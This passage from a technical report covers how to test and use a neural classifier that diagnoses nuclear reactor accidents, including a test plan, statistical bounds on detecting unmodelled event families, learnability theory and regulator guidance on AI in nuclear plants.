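| Second failure | 20 pairs × 3 combinations of severity × 2 delays | 120 | Full name, agreed partial name or "unknown" |
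| Operator action | 4 accidents × 3 severities × 2 actions × 2 delays | 48 | Same name as without the action |
| Faulty sensors | 60 existing test runs × 7 channels × 5 kinds of error | 2,100 edited records | Accident name, or "unknown" if the bad channel was essential |
| Second simulator | 12 listed types × 5 severities (60); 6 unlisted events × 10 versions (60) | 120 | Accident name for the first 60, "unknown" for the others |
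| Test facility | Experiments with enough matching channels | About 10 | Name or "unknown", fixed beforehand |
| Blind replay | 10 accidents or serious incidents and 20 ordinary shutdowns | 30 | As labelled by the two engineers |

The first four tests need 270 new PCTRAN runs. Qi and colleagues needed a little over an hour per run, so 270 runs would take about 300 hours, or 12 and a half days, on one computer. The tester also needs a version of each operator-action run without the action, but can take those from NPPAD if the severities match. The six accident types at hot zero power are the LOCAs, tube ruptures and steam line breaks. Load rejection is excluded because the turbine has no load at hot zero power.

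The 2,100 edited records are the largest test by number of records, but they come from only 60 accidents. If the classifier misnames one of those accidents whatever the sensor fault, that single cause will produce 35 failures. The tester should therefore count results by original run as well as by record. If the classifier correctly names all 60 listed accidents in the second simulator, the upper limit on its error rate will be just below 5%. That limit is only a rough guide, because the accidents are points on a grid and not a random sample of real accidents.

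The tester should run the whole plan on one frozen version of the classifier. If the developer retrains it after a failure, say by adding runs at 50% power, those runs can no longer serve as a test, and the next round needs a different power level, such as 60%. The tester should also repeat the earlier tests, because retraining can change answers that were correct before. Facility experiments and plant records are hard to replace once a developer has used them to fix the classifier, so the tester should hold them back until the classifier has passed every test above them in the table.

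## What the results can support, and how the classifier may be used

A tester who has withheld several accident families and completed the test plan has thousands of results, most of them about listed accidents. The results provide much less evidence about events nobody modelled, because the amount of that evidence depends on how many different families the tester withheld and hardly at all on the number of runs in each.

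### Counting families instead of runs

SCOPE rejected 80.9% of its 482 unknown runs. If those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 77% to 84%. But the 100 moderator dilutions all have the same physical cause, and a network that misses one of them tends to miss the rest. A standard correction for grouped data gives the number of independent results that the runs are worth:

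$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $m$ the number of runs per family, and $\rho$ the correlation between the results of two runs from the same family. SCOPE has $n=482$ and $m\approx96$. If every run in a family gets the same result, $\rho=1$ and the 482 runs give as much information as five independent runs. With $\rho=0.5$, they give only as much as about ten.

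SCOPE's results were close to all or nothing within each family, so it is reasonable to count it as detecting four families out of five. The exact 95% interval comes from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the detection rate $q$ at which four or more successes in five would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would:

$$5q^4(1-q)+q^5=0.025,\qquad 1-q^5=0.025$$

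The solutions are about 28% and 99%. SCOPE's developer, Ahmad Aseeri, withheld four other families one at a time, and adding them gives seven out of nine, with an interval of 40% to 97%. That figure combines results from classifiers trained on different accidents, so it describes the method and not any finished program.

The tester has to decide beforehand what counts as detecting a family, for example rejecting at least 90% of its runs with every random seed. SCOPE rejected 36% of the steam line breaks, and without such a rule someone could call them "partly detected" and leave them out of the misses.

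Showing that a classifier misses fewer than 5% of unlisted families takes far more families than the nine graded in NPPAD. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in $n$ families would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=59$. With one miss, the tester needs 93 families. A perfect result on NPPAD's nine would only put the miss rate below about 28%. PCTRAN offers 20 standard malfunctions and 24 kinds of component failure. Even if all 44 were separate families, which they are not, detecting every one would leave an upper limit of 6.6% on the miss rate.

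The families also have to be independent of one another. The earlier results gave some reason to suspect that SCOPE detected its four easy families because their files start from slightly different values. If so, the four successes have one cause and count as one success.

### Withheld families are not a random sample

The binomial calculation wrongly assumes that the withheld families are random draws from the same population as future unmodelled events. Somebody thought of each withheld family, and a simulator could produce it. The interval of 28% to 99% therefore holds only if the next unmodelled event is like a random pick from the kinds of accident that dataset builders simulate.

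The results are probably too favourable, because most of the withheld families in NPPAD are single, clean faults, whereas a real surprise is often a familiar accident with a complication, such as a tube rupture with a stuck relief valve. Such an event can be a near unknown, the kind that rejection scores handle worst. This is partly offset because the classifier may still give a missed near unknown a useful name. The size of each effect is unknown, so widening the interval by a chosen amount would not correct the bias.

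The tests are still useful because they can disprove the claim that a classifier rejects every accident absent from its training. If the classifier misses one withheld family, the claim is false, however the tester chose that family. SCOPE's misses on moderator dilutions disprove the claim for SCOPE. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, but it is more convincing when the withheld families differ widely and the tester picked some of them because they looked hard.

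Testers can also use withheld families to rank designs. If two designs are equally good, each has an even chance of doing better on a given family, so the chance that the same design does better on all six families is 2/64, or about 3%. Six families can therefore be enough to prefer one design, although bounding the miss rate would take 59. Ties don't help with the ranking, and in Kim and colleagues' comparison of activation functions, only the steam line breaks separated the designs. The ranking still depends on which families are tested, but a biased choice of families does less harm here because both designs are tested on the same ones.

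### Estimating how often new kinds of event occur

Testing on withheld families measures what a classifier does with an unlisted event. How often such events occur is a separate question, and records of real events give a partial answer. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen is

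$$\hat P_{\text{new}}=\frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of recorded events and $N_1$ the number of kinds that occur exactly once among them. If 50 events include six kinds seen once, the estimate is 6/50, or 12%.

The reasoning is simple. Take one of the 50 events out of the record at random. Its kind is missing from the other 49 only if it was one of the six that occurred once, so the chance is 6/50. The next real event is in nearly the same position relative to the 50 as the removed event was relative to the 49. In symbols, if kind $i$ has probability $p_i$,

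$$\frac{E[N_1]}{N}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{N-1}$$

and the right-hand side is the average probability that an event is of a kind absent from the $N-1$ others. The formula needs no list of the unseen kinds and no guess at how many there are.

The Good–Turing estimate differs from $p$, the share of real events outside the accident catalogue. If the developer fixed the catalogue without looking at the 50 events, a tester can estimate $p$ directly as the fraction of those events that the catalogue lacks. Good–Turing estimates the share of later events that would still be new after the developer had added every recorded kind to the catalogue, which is about 12% in this example.

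Because six is a small count, the estimate has a wide 95% range, roughly 4% to 26% if the count is treated as a Poisson variable. The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of event. It would approach 100% if each size of pipe break were its own kind, since nearly every event would then be unique, and it would be much lower if all leaks were one kind. The tester should define kinds by the same written rule that defines the accident families.

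Good–Turing also assumes that events occur independently and that their probabilities stay fixed, which is not quite true of nuclear plants. Operators and regulators change equipment and procedures after a serious event, partly to prevent it from happening again. A kind of event that occurred once and is now impossible still counts towards $N_1$. But ageing components and new digital controls create kinds of failure that the old record could not contain. A design flaw shared by several plants can also cause three similar events in a year, which makes the record more repetitive than it would be if events were independent.

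Changes in reporting rules distort the estimate further. When a regulator lowers the reporting threshold, kinds of event that occurred all along enter the record for the first time, and when it raises the threshold, they stop being recorded even though they still occur. One check is to split the record by date, compute the estimate from the first half and see what share of the next few events were of new kinds. If the estimate was 12% and four of the next ten events were of new kinds, the assumptions behind it have probably failed.

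### How many events get a confident wrong name

The earlier two-term error formula was for a classifier that always names an accident. With rejection, the share of all events that get a wrong name is

$$M=(1-p)(1-f)(1-a)+p\,(1-d)$$

where $f$ is the false rejection rate, $a$ the accuracy on known events that the classifier accepts, and $d$ the share of unknown events it rejects. The first term covers listed accidents that it accepts and misnames, and the second covers missed unknowns.

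The table gives the results for 1,000 events, 10% of them outside the catalogue, with 4% false rejections and an assumed 99% accuracy on accepted known events. The detection rates of 83% and 9% are close to SCOPE's average over its withheld families and its result for moderator dilution, respectively.

| Outcome | No rejection | 83% of unknowns caught | 9% of unknowns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed accident, right name | 891 | 855 | 855 |
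| Listed accident, wrong name | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Unlisted event, given a listed name | 100 | 17 | 91 |
| Listed accident, "unknown" | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| Unlisted event, "unknown" | 0 | 83 | 9 |
| Share of events misnamed | 10.9% | 2.6% | 10.0% |

If the classifier catches 9% of unknowns, rejection hardly reduces the misdiagnoses and leaves 36 listed accidents unnamed. An "unknown" label is also less informative to the operators. The share of rejected events that really are unlisted falls from 70% in the middle column to 20% in the last, where four out of five rejected events would be accidents the classifier was trained on.

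Almost all of the uncertainty comes from $d$. Setting $d$ to the ends of the five-family interval, 28% and 99%, gives misdiagnosis rates of 8.0% and about 1%.

The formula also helps in choosing the threshold. In *Safety-Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Prediction via Contrastive Embeddings for Safety-Critical Systems*, relaxing the limit on false rejections from 5% to 10% raised actual false rejections from 3.8% to 6.2% and detection from 80.9% to 82.8%. If 10% of 1,000 events are unlisted, that means about 22 more false rejections and two more unlisted events detected. The looser limit is therefore better only if missing an unlisted event does at least about 11 times as much harm as a false rejection. The gain in detection is also smaller than the spread between seeds, so it may not be real.

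### When a program can learn to detect unknowns

More training data may not solve the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) study it using probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, which calls a task learnable if, given enough examples, a program's error gets close to the lowest that any available rule could achieve. They find a condition that every learnable case must satisfy, and use it to prove that in several scenarios no algorithm can learn the task.

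For example, suppose the same sensor record can come from a tube rupture, which is on the list, or from an unlisted steam line break. The best answer is "unknown" if the steam line break is nine times as common, and "tube rupture" if the tube rupture is nine times as common. The training data contain only the tube ruptures, so they are identical in both cases and produce the same program. Whatever that program answers for this record, it will be wrong nine times out of ten in one of the two cases, and more simulated tube ruptures would not help.

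Detection becomes possible if the developer can assume something about the unlisted accidents. Suppose that the record of every unlisted accident is at least $\delta$ away from every possible listed record, and that every possible listed record is closer than $\delta/2$ to some training run. A program that rejects anything farther than $\delta/2$ from its nearest training run then makes no rejection errors. Fang and Li also note that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, and they identify when detection is learnable in several more realistic settings.

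Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic because detection often works reasonably well. They separate uniform learnability, where one number of examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement. In the distance example, some finite number of runs is enough for any given $\delta$, but no single number is enough for every $\delta$, because the gap could always be smaller.

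The weaker guarantee is hard for a nuclear developer to use because nobody knows $\delta$ for unmodelled events. The developer therefore cannot tell when the simulations are dense enough. Any claim to detect unmodelled events rests on an assumption about those events, and the developer should state that assumption.

The theory also does not account for every failure. Aseeri's plot of SCOPE's internal features shows moderator dilutions in a region largely separate from the known families. Reducing 32 dimensions to two, as such plots do, can exaggerate separation. But if the separation is real, the dilutions' records differ from those of the known families, and a better score might detect them.

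### What regulators say about validation

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) reach a similar conclusion from engineering practice. Their *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) states that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system, and that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance of safety. Confidence has to come from the surrounding design, for instance from independent systems that limit the harm when the AI fails. The regulators describe these as considerations, not requirements or guidance.

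Conformal calibration does not contradict them, because it limits only false rejections. A plant's risk analysis would need the probability that the classifier gives an event a dangerous wrong name. Without it, an analyst can use the earlier pessimistic calculation, in which the classifier gives every unlisted event a dangerous wrong name.

The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, warns that validation results may not hold for rare events missing from both the training and the validation data. It suggests blocking a system's use in the range where validation shows it to be unreliable, or telling the operators to take over there. It also treats 100% accuracy as a likely sign that the test set is too limited or too similar to the training data. By that standard, Choi and Lee's classifier needs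 a harder test, because it got all 453 diagnoses right. The publication gives expert opinion and does not represent a consensus of the IAEA's member states.

Based on a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, the US NRC considers its existing framework generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. (The agency now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to its *Super Intelligence* page.) *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, an NRC presentation by Dennis (2025), reports that the contractor found potential gaps in 71 guides and recommended new guidance on topics including systematic testing for rare events and fail-safe design. Dennis observes that without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it hard to judge whether a submission is complete.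 The working group considered writing new regulations and changing nothing to be among the less desirable options.

So the American rules may well permit an accident classifier, but they don't yet specify how to show that it can handle events outside its catalogue. Neither the three regulators' paper nor Dennis's presentation sets a minimum detection rate or a number of families to withhold.

Joint trials have not filled this gap. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an exercise in which regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical system for detecting anomalies in live plant data, rather than for classifying accidents. The participants concluded that a system's ability to explain its output is not enough where safety is at stake, and that independent layers of protection remain essential. They recommended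 developing standards for verifying and validating AI. In May, the British regulator, ONR (2026), reported on its own trial, which covered computer vision and data classification.

### What a test report may claim

A test report can make firm statements about listed accidents under the conditions tested, and statements about named withheld families. It should not combine these into a reliability figure for "unknown accidents". For SCOPE, a defensible summary would be something like this:

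On simulated accidents at full power, with the limit on false rejections set at 5%, the classifier rejected 3.8% of the runs from four trained families. It rejected about 100% of the runs from four withheld families and 8.8% of those from a fifth, moderator dilution. In a separate test that withheld steam line breaks, it rejected 36% of those runs. These results do not establish a detection rate for events outside the simulated catalogue.

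The paper goes further, arguing that perfect accuracy on accepted runs "ensures reliable diagnosis when the system expresses confidence". But that accuracy figure leaves out the roughly 91% of moderator dilutions that SCOPE accepted and labelled as pipe breaks or tube ruptures.

A report should also state when each result becomes available. SCOPE classifies a run by a majority vote over all its windows, so its reported accuracy applies to complete runs, which in NPPAD last more than an hour on average. Operators need the classification in the first few minutes, when only a few windows are available. A developer can take the vote at 5, 10 and 30 minutes and report the accuracy at each time.

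### Advice or automatic action

The three regulators sort AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the system acts. A classifier that displays a name for operators to check belongs with the less independent systems. One that starts or stops safety equipment belongs in the most demanding group, because people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect. The five-family interval for the miss rate runs from 1% to 72%, so the kind of evidence described so far would not justify automatic action on the name alone.

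Displaying the name does not remove the risk. An advisory system with a good record can lead operators to stop checking it, and the regulators warn that operators are then no longer an effective backup. The IAEA describes a related problem called clumsy automation, in which a system makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. An accident classifier could easily do this by correctly naming a plain pipe break that the crew would have recognised anyway, then misnaming a confusing event when they most needed help.

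Some precautions follow from these failures. The display can show readings that conflict with the classifier's diagnosis, such as a rising pressuriser level when it has diagnosed a pipe break. The crew can write down their own diagnosis before seeing the classifier's. Conventional interlocks can prevent any classifier output from reducing safety injection. Aseeri similarly intends SCOPE to supplement existing protection and monitoring systems, not replace them.

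After Three Mile Island, the NRC studied whether a computer could simulate a plant quickly and accurately enough to guide operators during an accident. After two years of research, it concluded that this was not feasible and redirected the project to help safety analysts. Faster computers have since solved much of the speed problem, and a trained network produces a result in milliseconds. The accuracy problem remains, because errors in the simulations carry over to a network trained on them.

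### Procedures that work without a diagnosis

Operators don't always need to know which accident has occurred. Before 1979, emergency procedures were mostly event-based, so the crew first decided what had happened and then followed the procedure for that accident. After Three Mile Island, the industry added symptom-based procedures, which tell the crew how to respond to the plant's condition whatever caused it.

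These procedures are organised around a few safety functions. In the widely used Westinghouse version, the crew checks that the chain reaction has stopped, that the core is being cooled, that the steam generators are removing heat, that the primary loop and the containment are intact, and that there is enough water. For each function, the crew follows a short decision tree from measured values to an action. If the temperature at the core exit is too high, for example, the crew works to restore cooling, whether the cause is a pipe break, a stuck valve or a fault nobody has seen before.

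The rule for stopping safety injection shows the advantage. It typically requires that the primary water is safely below its boiling point, the steam generators are removing heat, the pressure is stable or rising, and the pressuriser holds enough water. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators were dry and the pressure was falling, so the rule would have required the crew to leave the injection on despite the high pressuriser level, even if they did not know about the stuck valve.

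Identifying the accident is still useful, for instance in a tube rupture, where the crew needs to isolate the damaged steam generator. Modern procedures therefore combine event-specific steps for recognised accidents with continuous background checks of the safety functions. This is why the Choi and Lee study could describe emergency procedures as branching by accident type.

A classifier fits into this arrangement if its output can only help the crew choose among event-specific steps and can never suspend the background checks. If it outputs "unknown", the crew follows the symptom-based procedures, as it would without a classifier, so the crew loses some time after a false rejection. If it misidentifies an unlisted event, the background checks should catch a deteriorating safety function, although the crew may have lost several minutes on the wrong steps.

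Symptom-based procedures also depend on working instruments, and a false pressure reading can mislead a decision tree as well as a network. The people who designed the procedures also chose the thresholds by analysing accidents they could imagine. But they had to anticipate only the ways in which a plant can become unsafe, which are far fewer than the combinations of failures that can make it unsafe.

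The test plan can include a trial in a training simulator. Crews face accidents that are not on the classifier's list, and the display shows either a correct "unknown" or a wrong accident name. The tester measures how long each crew takes to restore the threatened safety function, and compares the times with those of a control group without the classifier to see whether it helps at all. If crews shown a wrong name do much worse than the control group, the background checks are not protecting them enough.

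### Logging events and retesting

Once the classifier is in use, the plant should save the complete sensor record of every reactor shutdown and serious disturbance, with the classifier's answers and scores. Saving only the rejected events would leave out the missed unknowns, which the classifier accepted. After an investigation establishes what happened, an engineer compares the finding with the accident catalogue.

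A failed calibration can show up in the log after relatively few events. Suppose the limit on false rejections is 5% and the classifier rejects four of the first 20 events that investigators identify as listed accidents. If the true rate were 5%, four or more rejections would occur only 1.6% of the time. The real records probably differ from the simulated calibration runs, and the developer should find out how before adjusting the threshold. One plant may take decades to collect 20 such events, so operators of similar plants would have to pool their records.

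A newly identified kind of event belongs in the catalogue, and the developer can simulate variations of it for the next training set. The developer then has to repeat the whole test plan on the retrained classifier, with at least one family or recorded event not used before, because retraining could introduce new errors. For instance, training on stuck relief valves could cause the classifier to mislabel some small pipe breaks.

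The classifier should stay fixed between formal updates. The IAEA notes that a fixed model keeps its qualification until someone replaces it, whereas a model that keeps learning needs continuous or repeated validation.
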